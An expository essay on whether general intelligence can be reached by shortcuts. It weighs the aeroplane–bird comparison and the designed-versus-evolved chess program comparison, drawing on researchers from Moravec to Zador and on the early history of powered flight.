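# Are there shortcuts to general intelligence? The comparisons with aeroplanes and birds, and with chess engines and genetic algorithms

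## The question and the two comparisons

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, as people do. Evolution produced it in the human brain after several hundred million years of selection among animals with nervous systems. Engineers could try to build a machine with the same ability by copying the brain or by rerunning its evolution on a computer, but either would be an enormous undertaking. A shortcut is a way to reach general intelligence that avoids copying the brain, repeating evolution's search, or both. People have argued for decades about whether one exists.

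Two comparisons help frame that argument. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, which suggests that engineers can match nature without imitating it. People designed the famous chess programs, but researchers have bred others by artificial evolution, which raises the question of whether building a general intelligence is more like designing a chess program or breeding one.

Generality comes in degrees. In a 2008 doctoral dissertation, Shane Legg defined an agent's intelligence as how well it can reach its goals across many different environments, and Manning's *Safe Superintelligence* starts from this definition. The web page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* illustrates generality with two people, Alice and Beth, who each move to a new town. Alice memorises the turns to the shops and to her office, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes,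 but Beth can drive anywhere and could even help to lay out the streets of another town. On this view, a system's generality depends on how much it can learn, and how much it already knows is a poor guide to that.

### Three claims inside one word

The word "shortcut" combines three separate claims. The claim about mechanism is that a machine can be generally intelligent without working the way the brain does. The claim about search is that people can find a working design with far less trial and error than evolution needed. The claim about generality is that a design found by a shortcut can be general rather than good at only one task.

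Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves in a way that no human player does, and its engineers did not need to rerun evolution. But because it could play only chess, it does not strictly establish even the claim about mechanism, which concerns general intelligence. It shows that one demanding mental task does not require a brain-like mechanism. Its narrowness may even have helped. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence* uses Deep Blue to illustrate that flexible systems are less efficient. If its designers had also made it learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness, it would not have become champion, all else being equal.

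Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a detailed simulation of it, would be nearly the opposite case. In the online discussion *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Katja Grace described it as "stealing" a technology instead of designing one from scratch. An emulation would be general, and its builders would not have to repeat evolution's search, but it would work the same way the brain does. A program that emerged from a full rerun of evolution might have inner workings unlike those of any animal, but its makers would have skipped none of the search.

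### The comparison with flight

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador puts the comparison in a sentence, on the way to rejecting it. Aeroplanes are very different from birds, Zador writes in *A critique of pure learning*, so one could imagine an intelligent machine that runs on very different principles from an organism. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Birds fly by flapping their wings.
2. Aeroplanes also fly, and they do not flap.
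3. So a machine can share an ability with an animal without sharing the animal's mechanism.
4. General intelligence is like flight in this respect: more than one mechanism can produce it.
5. Therefore a machine can be generally intelligent without working as the brain works.

People agree on the facts about birds and aeroplanes but dispute whether intelligence is like flight. *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers* counts at least four separate origins of powered flight, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and finds no single "solution" among them. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, so biology offers no similar range of designs for it. Zador objects that what people demand of a "general" machine matches human capacities so closely that only something with a brain-like structure could provide it. If that is right, general intelligence should be compared to doing everything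 a bird does, rather than to flight alone.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the claim about mechanism. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew a different conclusion from flight. He argued that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and that existing minds likewise show that machine intelligence is possible. His argument relies only on the existence of a working example, so it would hold even if every aeroplane flapped its wings.

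The comparison can't show how much search is needed without a further premise about how engineers found their designs. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes supplies one in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Engineers who wanted a wing-flapping machine studied animals and aerodynamics, used whatever tools they had, and tested and revised their designs, rather than running many generations of automated search over body plans. The example is useful because the engineers avoided that search even though they copied the flapping mechanism.

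### How people design, breed and train programs

A chess engine is a program that plays chess by searching through possible moves and scoring the positions they lead to. It lists the legal moves, then the legal replies to each, and so on down to some depth. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking two moves ahead for each side means 35⁴, or roughly 1.5 million, lines of play. At the end of each line, an evaluation function scores the position without looking further ahead. A crude one adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The engine then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks its best option, and plays the move with the best resulting score.

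Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a chess machine that would have searched the tree of moves exhaustively. *Computers and chess masters* contrasts this with human players, who concentrate on a few promising moves. People supplied the chess knowledge in the early engines. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* attributes the engines' superhuman strength to evaluating orders of magnitude more variations than a person can.

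A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate designs, varies them at random and lets the best-scoring ones reproduce. A fitness function scores each candidate. In a toy problem, a candidate is a row of six digits, each 0 or 1, and its fitness is the number of 1s. The program starts with four random candidates. In each generation, it scores all four and keeps the best two as parents. It cuts both parents at the same place and swaps their tails to make two children, then cuts them at another place to make two more. Finally, it mutates one child by flipping a randomly chosen digit.

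| Stage | Candidates, with fitness | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 010010 (2), 110100 (3), 001000 (1), 101011 (4) | 2.5 |
| Generation 1 | 110011 (4), 101100 (3), 111011 (5), 100101 (3) | 3.75 |
| Generation 2 | 111111 (6), 110011 (4), 110011 (4), 111011 (5) | 4.75 |

The parents of generation 1 are 110100 and 101011. Cutting them after the third digit gives 110011 and 101100, and cutting them after the second gives 111011 and 100100. A mutation then changes 100100 to 100101. The next two parents, 111011 and 110011, both have a 0 in fourth place, so swapping cannot produce a perfect row. Only a mutation can, and in this run one does. The chance of that was only one in twelve, because only two of the 24 digits in the four children would have completed a row if changed.

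The algorithm found the best of 64 possible rows after scoring twelve candidates because the fitness function gave partial credit. If the function had scored 111111 as 1 and everything else as 0, all the starting candidates would have tied at zero, selection would have had no basis for choosing among them, and the search would have been random. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same issue about intelligence. A smooth path of small improvements may lead from primitive nervous systems to human brains, or workable designs may be so rare that evolution needed extraordinary luck.

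Most current AI systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent, which is another kind of search. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, and gradient descent repeatedly nudges those numbers in the direction that reduces the network's error. Suppose there is only one number, w, and the error is (w − 3)². At w = 1 the error is 4 and its slope is −4, so increasing w will help. A step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 1.4 and cuts the error to 2.56. The next step moves w to 1.72 and cuts the error to about 1.64. Each trial in a genetic algorithm provides only a score, whereas each step of gradient descent also provides the direction in which to move every number, which is a lot of extra information when there are billions of them.

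An Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. A player who leads by d points has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half. The expected score is 0.5 for equal players, about 0.76 for a player with a 200-point lead, and about 0.91 for one with a 400-point lead.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOPS is the number of such operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give a figure of about 1,000 FLOPS for simulating one neuron with a very simple model, so simulating an hour of that neuron's activity takes about 3.6 million FLOP. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so confusing the total with the rate can make an estimate for a year-long computation wrong by that factor.

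### Two readings of the chess comparison

On the designer reading, the builder of general intelligence is in the same position as the designer of a chess engine. People wrote strong engines with some years of work on search and evaluation. To evolve one from nothing, a breeder would have to start with random strings of instructions, very few of which would make even a legal move, and wait for selection to turn them into a player. This would very probably take vastly more resources. If so, the resources needed to find something by blind search are a poor guide to those needed to design it, and engineers need not match the computation required to reproduce evolution, which Shulman and Bostrom put far beyond the computers of 2012.

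The gap in resources is a plausible guess, not a measurement, because genetic algorithms for chess generally get a large head start. *Phoenix* (2016) describes a player trained "from scratch" that reached the level of an International Master after 1,000 generations. However, the algorithm evolved only a small set of parameters in tables that engines use to judge positions. People supplied the rest of the program, including the idea of such tables.

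Byrnes reaches a conclusion close to the designer reading, but he argues from flight and the history of machine learning, not from chess. He reasons that automated search suits programs that need little computation to run, so that millions of trials are feasible, and that are too complicated for a person to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. By contrast, one run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the principles behind it are few and simple. Byrnes expects a general intelligence to be a learning algorithm and therefore expects people to design it. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that the right learning algorithm is simple enough for people to find.

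Eliezer Yudkowsky says explicitly in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the computing power needed to build a general intelligence depends on how much the builders understand. Builders who really understood the problem could make do with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. By the same reasoning, builders who understand little need much more computing power.

The breeder reading starts from that point. The designer of a chess engine had exact rules, a clear goal and a known method of search. *Chess AI* opens with John von Neumann's remark that chess is "a well-defined form of computation" with a right procedure in any position. The builder of general intelligence has no such specification and may have only blind search. In that case, the fact that chess engines need few resources is weak evidence that general intelligence would too.

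Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, makes the underlying point about games in general, without mentioning genetic algorithms. A game-playing program can represent the whole board and consider every legal move, whereas the world is vast, varied and hard to measure, and the possible actions are almost unlimited. For example, a program that prints a string of fewer than 50 letters, in capitals or lower case, has about 10⁸⁴ strings to choose from, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Tomasik therefore discounted success at games as a sign that general intelligence was near. His argument is less directly relevant to whether people must resort to blind search, because a good idea can solve a problem far larger than chess.

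The lack of a specification for general intelligence is a problem for evolutionary search as well as for design, because blind search also needs a goal, in the form of a fitness function. Chess programs can be scored by having them play and counting their wins, but nobody has an equally simple test for general intelligence. One participant in Grace's reading group, writing as leplen, asked whether anyone could devise a series of fitness functions that would guide a randomly evolving program to it. Shulman and Bostrom note that scoring the candidates typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary search, and that scoring them for intelligence would plausibly mean simulating each candidate's development, learning and thought.

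Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that roughly match these readings. Both assume that evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck. One adds that a problem of that difficulty should not be extremely hard for engineers, whatever method they use, and the other that computers will become fast enough for genetic algorithms to match the relevant part of evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. Chess might provide that support, but the breeder reading is a reason to doubt that the example generalises.

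Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, compared engineering a general AI by hand with building an algorithm that would generate one, as Darwinian evolution generated people. Clune thought the two approaches were about equally promising and the second might be faster, and urged researchers to shift a substantial share of their effort to it.

Builders can also be in both positions at once. In Byrnes's example, engineers who train a network to play Pac-Man write the learning algorithm themselves, and gradient descent then finds a player whose workings they may not understand. Byrnes therefore asks whether the engineers or gradient descent did most of the design work. If a search only adjusts a few settings in a program that people wrote and understand, he does not count it as repeating what evolution did.

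## What AI researchers have used the comparison with flight to argue

AI researchers have drawn three different conclusions from the aeroplane, and a person can accept one and reject the others. Some argue that since people learned to fly, which animals could already do, they should also be able to build machines that think. Some argue that researchers can ignore biology, because aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Others argue that researchers should look for general principles of intelligence, comparable to the aerodynamics that governs both gulls and airliners.

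### Proof of possibility and the case for bigger computers

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued from birds, bats and insects under the heading "Harangue", and he wanted the argument to show more than possibility. He first surveyed clever animals. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes independently of vertebrates, and he described a filmed octopus that worked out how to uncork a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. He noted that birds learn some difficult tasks better than most mammals do, using forebrain regions that mammals lack. So intelligence, like flight, evolved independently several times, though not to the human level.

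Moravec needed a premise about search to get from "possible" to "feasible", and he supplied it in a revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978). He reasoned that if a device is so hard to design that our technology cannot build it, we should not expect to find it in nature either, so whatever evolution has produced cannot be impossibly hard to design. This assumes that engineers search at least as well as evolution did and that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky. Moravec also became a little more cautious about timing. In 1976 he expected people to match natural intelligence "in short order", but in 1978 he expected it to take about as long as other technologies had.

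Moravec also used flight to argue that AI researchers were doing things in the wrong order, looking for efficient programs on weak computers when they should first have obtained more computing power. Without enough power for its weight, he wrote, an aircraft is heartbreakingly difficult to design, and he gave Samuel Langley's steam-powered machines as an example. With enough power, even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers refined their aerodynamics after they had some poor aeroplanes to experiment with.

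Moravec estimated how far computers fell short of human vision. He reckoned that the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image ten times a second, or 10,000 whole-image operations per second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times too slow. Moravec divided this by about ten because a computer might skip some of the work. He thought electronics could close the gap within a decade.

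*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a reply that survives among the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The commentator doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a thousand times faster than Moravec was asking for, and thought that existing computers could achieve it if people programmed them well enough. The commentator also used Moravec's own figures to argue that a PDP-10, at 160 seconds per operation, could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed was all that was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate a machine that could see, only very slowly. This is a good objection, though the commentator underrates how much researchers learn from being able to run an experiment hundreds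 of times. The commentator conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

The disagreement was partly about money, because the comparison with engines was an argument for spending on hardware before the theory was ready. Moravec complained in 1978 that the field avoided acknowledging its lack of computing power, partly because researchers feared that admitting it would make AI look impractical and cost them their funding. Moravec (1998) gave two reasons why AI had gone without more power. The minor one was that McCarthy and others did not believe it was necessary and passed that attitude on to their students. The major one was that the few millions spent on AI over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer.

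Moravec's estimate of a decade was far too short, but later events have supported his view of the value of raw power more than the commentator's. The blog New Savanna (2026) carried the account of a researcher whose clever methods lost in early 2021 to a simple system that used vastly more computing power. The researcher then discovered that Moravec had set out the same theory in 1976.

One way to resist the proof of possibility is to define intelligence so that only brains can have it. Boing Boing (2010) recommended a parody of this, *Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, in which learned birds define true flight as feathered and flapping, which excludes bats, insects and aeroplanes. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a more serious doubter, who suspects that people will have to breed flying machines through generations of crashes.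 The parody works against anyone who defines intelligence by its mechanism, but not against a sceptic who points to tasks that machines cannot yet do.

### An aerodynamics of thought

The neuroscientist David Marr wrote in *Vision* (1982) that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. He argued that people have to understand aerodynamics before the feathers and the shapes of wings make sense.

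Marr's remark implies that engineers will not get far by copying the details of neurons without a theory of what the neurons are for. But Marr was trying to explain how brains see, and he wanted the theory so that he could make sense of the neurons. He objected to studying *only* neurons, so his remark doesn't support ignoring them altogether.

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made the fullest case for principles over imitation in their 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. They criticised the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. They pointed out that people had pursued flight in the same way for centuries, trying to make something that flew just like a bird. No aircraft would pass such a test even now. One winning program in the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's test, sometimes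 mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford compared this sort of effort to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

They thought it was reasonable for the early imitators to copy as much as possible when nobody knew how birds flew, because copying could show which parts mattered. But they argued that progress came only when inventors stopped imitating birds and worked on separate problems, such as lift, stability and control. They claimed that the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, came from experiments with artificial flyers, and that people could recognise it in a gull's wing only afterwards. Smithsonian Magazine (2020) gives birds more credit: watching them may have stalled progress towards powered flight, but gliding birds inspired inventors to build fixed, curved wings. According to TU Delft's *Fly like a bird*, even the Wright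 brothers studied how birds change the shape of their wings to turn.

The advice to look for principles could still be sound if that history is wrong, but only if there are principles to find. Hayes and Ford proposed that psychology corresponds to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering and computer science to aerodynamics. Ford (2019) later suggested in a talk abstract that laws of thought apply to any reasoner as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing, and that computation may be the air that holds thought up. This is more a hope than a finding. Aerodynamics lets a designer calculate roughly how much lift a wing will produce before anyone builds it. Hayes and Ford thought computer science should do the same for thinking machines, but they offered no law that would predict how intelligent a program will be.

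Hayes and Ford were also not trying to reach general intelligence. Critics called expert systems "brittle" because these programs, which apply specialist knowledge in one field, didn't work outside it. Hayes and Ford replied that nobody criticises most machines for this, and they looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants" for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns. They wanted AI to amplify people's mental abilities as hydraulic power amplifies muscles. Their version of the comparison supports the claim about mechanism for individual abilities, but does not address the claim about generality.

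The comparison also helped the field's reputation. Frederick Allen had written in *The Atlantic* in 1994 that traditional AI was "a backwater at best". Hayes and Ford admitted that he was right if the field's purpose was to pass the Turing test, but argued that AI was already a success if its purpose was to build useful cognitive machinery, with its methods used in cameras and copiers.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar argument in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They write that "artificial flight" succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and learned about aerodynamics, and that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that can fool pigeons into taking them for pigeons. They use the comparison to explain why AI researchers have put little effort into the Turing test and prefer to study the principles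 of intelligence. The passage oversimplifies the history and doesn't address how hard those principles will be to find.

### Permission to ignore biology

Speech recognition was the field in which the remark about flapping did the most work. Frederick Jelinek led a group at IBM that, from 1972, treated the problem as one of statistics, while most of its rivals in a programme funded by the US defence research agency ARPA relied on templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, described the method. Let *A* be the recorded sound and *W* a possible string of words. The recogniser looks for the string that maximises

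P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*),

where the first factor is the probability that someone saying *W* would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say *W* at all. If a sound fits "their house" and "there house" equally well, the second factor settles the matter, because the first phrase is far more common. Jelinek's group estimated P(*W*) largely by counting sequences of three words in a large body of text. Nothing in the formula requires a model of the ear or a theory of grammar.

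Many linguists disliked this. When the group submitted its first results on machine translation to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer rejected the paper, commenting that "the crude force of computers is not science". An engineer facing such criticism can point to the aeroplane, which flies well without resembling a bird.

Jelinek's own remark was milder than the slogan. In a 1996 article in the journal *Speech Communication*, he wrote that aeroplanes do not flap their wings "but have wings nevertheless", and that of course engineers should try to build in what they know about hearing and speech production. He recalled that the IBM group felt sure a grammatical approach would beat its crude word counts. In 1987 the group commissioned a large collection of parsed English sentences from the University of Lancaster, and it later won a National Science Foundation grant for work on grammar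 with the University of Pennsylvania. The group insisted that the grammar should come from data. Jelinek also lobbied ARPA's successor, DARPA, for a large American collection of text, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium. So the statistical camp's success changed what funders paid for, as well as which methods people used.

The camp that favoured learning from data won decisively. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) draws on two surveys of papers at computational linguistics meetings and describes the shift as striking and no longer controversial. It also describes the shift as part of a longer pattern, with the field swinging between data and built-in structure every couple of decades.

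Hynek Hermansky, a speech engineer, accepted that statistical methods had won, and thought this was partly because people's knowledge of human speech was incomplete and sometimes wrong. In *Should recognizers have ears?* (1998), he nevertheless argued for borrowing selectively from hearing. A speech signal carries roughly 40,000 bits of information per second, while the same words in writing carry fewer than 60. A recogniser therefore has to discard nearly all the information in the signal, and the limits of human hearing are a good guide to what it can discard. Engineers already commonly analysed sound on frequency scales modelled on the ear, and Hermansky noted that even the most ardent opponents of such borrowing did so in their everyday work.

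The speech recognisers can transcribe speech without listening as people do, but that doesn't show that studying the ear was a waste of time. Researchers might have succeeded sooner if they had drawn more on biology.

Linguists have since used the same comparison to defend their own subject. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi had argued that modern language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, which holds that children are born with much of the structure they need. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that we learn little from jets about how birds fly, and that nobody concludes from a jet that birds burn jet fuel. They pointed out that a child hears at most about ten million words a year, while the language model GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that rate, a child would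 need something like 30,000 years to hear as much. Engineers who use the aeroplane to dismiss biology have to accept that if very different mechanisms can produce the same performance, a machine's performance is weak evidence about how people do it.

### The catapult and the branch

In *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), Dileep George, of the AI company Vicarious, called it ironic that people cite non-flapping aeroplanes as a reason to ignore biology. The idea that flight does not require flapping, he wrote, came from watching eagles soar on rising air.

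George's main objection is a comic strip in which a flight researcher who refuses to look at birds writes down an objective for flight, optimises for it and ends up with a catapult. George accepted that catapults send things through the air and are better than flying for some purposes. But the researcher has met the stated objective and missed the ability it was supposed to capture. George thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had done something similar. His example was a program that played the video game Breakout at a "human level" until someone changed the brightness of the screen, which would not bother a person.

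This objection concerns generality more than mechanism, and it is serious because any search finds what its objective rewards. But studying birds may not be the only way to fix the problem. A researcher could also notice that the catapult does not steer, and write a better objective. George himself proposed that comparisons with human performance should require learning from few examples, coping with data unlike the training data, and handling new questions and tasks. A machine that works nothing like a brain could pass these tests.

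George's second reason for studying the brain was that doing so shortens the search for general intelligence. He held that evolution had found a set of assumptions about the world that let people learn quickly without making their intelligence narrow. Evolution's search was also easier because its building blocks, proteins and cells, already obeyed the physics of the world in which organisms had to survive. A computer search that began without such assumptions would be harder than evolution's and perhaps infeasible. He added that the human brain shows an intelligence as general as ours can exist, but is no evidence that an unlimited one can.

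Anthony Zador's earlier doubts about the comparison focused on what people mean by "general". He and 26 other researchers later criticised it more broadly in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022). They objected to the "usual refrain" that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. First, pioneers of aviation did study birds, and some engineers still do. Second, and more fundamentally, aeronautical engineers are not trying to achieve "bird-level" flight, whereas a major goal of AI is to match or exceed human-level intelligence. Engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would, they argued, be wise to study birds closely.

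Hayes and Ford had used almost the same example 27 years earlier. They doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on the branch of a tree, and took this as a reason not to make birds the standard. So the two sides agree about what aeroplanes cannot do but disagree about what AI is for. Being able to land on a branch is irrelevant if the goal is useful tools, but it may be the kind of ability that matters if the goal is a machine with the full range of human abilities.

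Even so, researchers can take a goal from nature without copying nature's method, so Zador and colleagues' advice to study animals depends on a further claim. They argue explicitly that researchers can find general-purpose circuits faster by using the optimisation that evolution has already done. This is also a proposed shortcut, because researchers would use evolution's results instead of repeating its whole search.

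Their best evidence is AI's own history. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual system, and reinforcement learning drew on research into how animals learn from reward. Their forecast looks weaker. They expected that matching the perception and movement of animals would be most of the work towards general AI, and that getting from there to human intelligence would be a considerably smaller step. Since 2022, AI has advanced furthest in language, mathematics and programming, without first matching the perception and movement of a mouse.

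Zador and colleagues also used the paper to appeal for money. They asked for a new generation of researchers trained in both neuroscience and AI, a shared computing platform on the model of a particle accelerator, and more basic research on how brains compute. They complained that American funding for such work came mostly through programmes with other purposes. If the slogan about birds and planes were right, there would be little reason to fund any of this, which helps to explain why they rebutted it.

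### A destination out of reach of wings

The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepted the comparison with flight but drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. His post *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written 117 years after the first aeroplane flights, likened the early decades of AI to balloons, kites and gliders. In this analogy, deep learning then solved the equivalent of the engine's power-to-weight problem, which Moravec had stressed, and powered flight began. Brooks expected deep learning to transform the world, as aviation did, but wrote that human-level intelligence "lies on the Moon". A century of improvements to the aeroplane would not get anyone there, because the journey needs rockets, which work on different principles.

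Brooks added that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. Surface gravity is proportional to radius for planets of the same density, because mass grows with the cube of the radius while the pull of a given mass at the surface falls with the square. Today's chemical rockets would probably struggle to put people into orbit from an Earth twice as wide, and might never manage it from one four times as wide. Two hundred years ago nobody could have said whether such rockets would reach the Moon, and Brooks thought people were equally ignorant about what human-level intelligence requires.

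Brooks's analogy illustrates his view without supporting it. He admitted that he had started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit. Its conclusion depends on his choice to compare reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. If he had compared it to crossing an ocean, the same history of aviation would have been a reason for patience and better engines.

A reader who replied to the post accepted that a great deal of work remained but objected to the comparison with reaching the Moon. There is nothing of interest between the Earth and the Moon, the reader argued, but there should be many useful machines and fragments of minds between today's AI and a human mind, and people could learn something from each. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry, in which people once believed that organic molecules required a vital force and then learned, step by step, to make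 increasingly complex ones. The reader allowed that such intermediate successes could mislead people into building ever longer ladders, but thought that they could also supply parts for the eventual rocket.

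## How the aeroplane was invented and what it owed to birds

People who argue from the aeroplane disagree about how it was invented. Hayes and Ford thought that inventors succeeded once they stopped imitating birds, while Zador and colleagues pointed out that aviation pioneers studied birds. The inventors' papers and letters partly support both views. They also record how many designs the inventors tried and how much their engines weighed, which helps answer how much search a shortcut needs.

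### Cayley and the separation of lift from thrust

A flapping wing holds a bird up and drives it forward, so an inventor who copied it had to solve both problems with one mechanism. In 1799 George Cayley, an English country squire, realised that a machine could use separate parts for the two jobs. History of Information, which draws on the historian Charles Gibbs-Smith, calls this the crucial step, because it freed Cayley from a centuries-old preoccupation with flapping machines. He designed an aeroplane with fixed wings, a tail and paddles to propel it, and in 1804 he flew a model glider.

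Large birds often skim along with their wings held still, which helped Cayley to stop thinking about flapping. He worked out the forces on such a bird in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809). The air pushes at right angles to the wing. If the wing tilts upwards by an angle θ from the direction of flight, part of that push acts upwards and must equal the bird's weight, *W*. The rest acts backwards and equals *W* × tan θ. A machine with fixed wings therefore needs only enough forward thrust to cancel the backward part. For a man and machine weighing 200 pounds, with wings tilted at six degrees, Cayley calculated a thrust of 200 × tan 6°, or about 21 pounds. He based the speed, 35 feet per second, on rooks, which have about a square foot of wing for each pound of weight.

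Cayley concluded that to fly, people needed only an engine that produced more power for its weight than animal muscle does. He thought they nearly had one, and sketched a one-horsepower steam engine that would weigh about 163 pounds with an hour's coal and water. But his own figures suggest that this engine could not have held up even its own weight. A thrust of 21 pounds at 35 feet per second takes about 1.3 horsepower, so one horsepower would hold up only about 150 pounds. Cayley expected flatter wing angles to reduce the power needed. He was also encouraged by a report that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had raised himself into the air with wings, but the report did not mention that a balloon carried most of Degen's weight.

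Cayley also believed he had already solved balance and steering, because he had watched his large glider sail steadily down from a hilltop. In 1809 he had a sound idea of how an aeroplane would work and knew which property of the engine mattered most, but he was wrong by most of a century about how close people were to flying.

### Lilienthal and the shape of the wing

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied storks and began measuring the lift of wings in 1867. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*, he used a whirling arm, which swings a test surface through the air in a circle. In *Bird Flight as a Basis of Aviation*, published in German in 1889 and in English in 1911, he compared a flat surface with a curved one of the same area at the same angle, and the curved one gave more lift relative to its drag.

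In an 1893 paper, *The Carrying Capacity of Arched Surfaces in Sailing Flight*, Lilienthal called the slight curvature of the wing the real secret of flying, and wrote that he and his brother had reached this conclusion "purely as a logical deduction from the flight of birds". Cayley had noticed in 1809 that a rook's hollow wing seemed to give more support than experiments on flat surfaces would predict. These accounts are strong evidence against Hayes and Ford's claim that the airfoil came from artificial flyers.

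Lilienthal then tested the idea with his own weight. His gliding wings had an area of 14 square metres, and in calm air he flew at about 9 metres per second. He calculated the lift in kilograms as

0.8 × 0.13 × 14 × 9² ≈ 118,

where 0.13 is the force on a square metre of flat plate facing a wind of one metre per second, and 0.8 is the fraction of that force that a curved wing produces at the angle he used. He and his apparatus weighed 100 kilograms, so the wings could carry him, as they did.

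He had learned from birds that a wing should be curved, but he had to find out by trial how deep the curve should be on a wing large enough for a man. In birds and in his small models, the best depth was about a twelfth of the wing's width. On the larger wings, it was between an eighteenth and a twentieth.

Lilienthal also studied flapping, and saw that the inner part of a gull's wing hardly moves and mostly holds the bird up, while the tips beat and pull it forward. So even a bird partly separates lift from thrust. Lilienthal planned to copy the beating tips, though he could have taken this separation as a reason to replace them with a propeller. He built a two-horsepower steam engine to make his own wing tips beat. He ends his chapter on the bird as a model by calling it useless to seek by other means what nature achieves so perfectly. In 1893 he was less dogmatic, and accepted that propellers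 might work and that only a trial could decide.

Otto Lilienthal's most useful decision was to learn to balance in the air before working on engines. He made about 2,000 glides from hills and a specially built tower, steering by swinging his legs and body to shift his weight. He died after a fall in 1896.

### The Wrights' three problems

The bicycle makers Wilbur and Orville Wright began serious work on flight in 1899. Like Moravec later, they took flying animals as evidence that people might fly too. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, says they also took encouragement from Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, because a scientist of his standing believed in human flight and had flown model aircraft.

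Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, divided the difficulties of building a flying machine into three groups: building wings that would lift it, generating and applying the power to drive it, and balancing and steering it in the air. He thought others had largely solved the problems of lift and power, leaving balance. Once someone worked that out, he wrote, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He was right about balance but soon found he had been too optimistic about lift.

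The brothers had designed their 1901 glider from published figures. They multiplied a standard pressure coefficient by the wing area in square feet, the square of the wind speed in miles per hour, and Lilienthal's value for a curved wing at three degrees:

0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds.

The glider and its pilot weighed 240 pounds, and a 17-mile-an-hour wind should have held them up. But it would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur suspected that the wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, the pressure coefficient was at least 20 per cent too high, and Lilienthal's value was nearly 50 per cent too high. Correcting all three brings the predicted lift down to about 100 pounds, and he thought stacking one wing above the other reduced the lift further.

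Histories disagree about Lilienthal's share of the blame. *The Wrights* credits the brothers with disproving his data, but *Kitty Hawk in a Box* says Wilbur found in later tests that the data were correct. The pressure coefficient was certainly a problem, and it was avoidable. Cayley had measured it in 1809, and his result comes to about 0.0039 in the Wrights' units, but 92 years later the brothers used the older, worse figure.

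The Wright brothers went home to Dayton, Ohio, and built their own instruments, including a small wind tunnel. *The Early History of the Airplane*, a collection of their articles, describes a wing as having thousands of possible combinations of outline, curvature, thickness and edge. After a preliminary survey, they chose nearly 50 surfaces whose differences would reveal what caused the differences in lift, rather than trying every combination or varying them at random. They measured each surface at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of two and a half degrees, which made roughly 900 measurements. The glider they built from the results made nearly 1,000 flights in the autumn of 1902.

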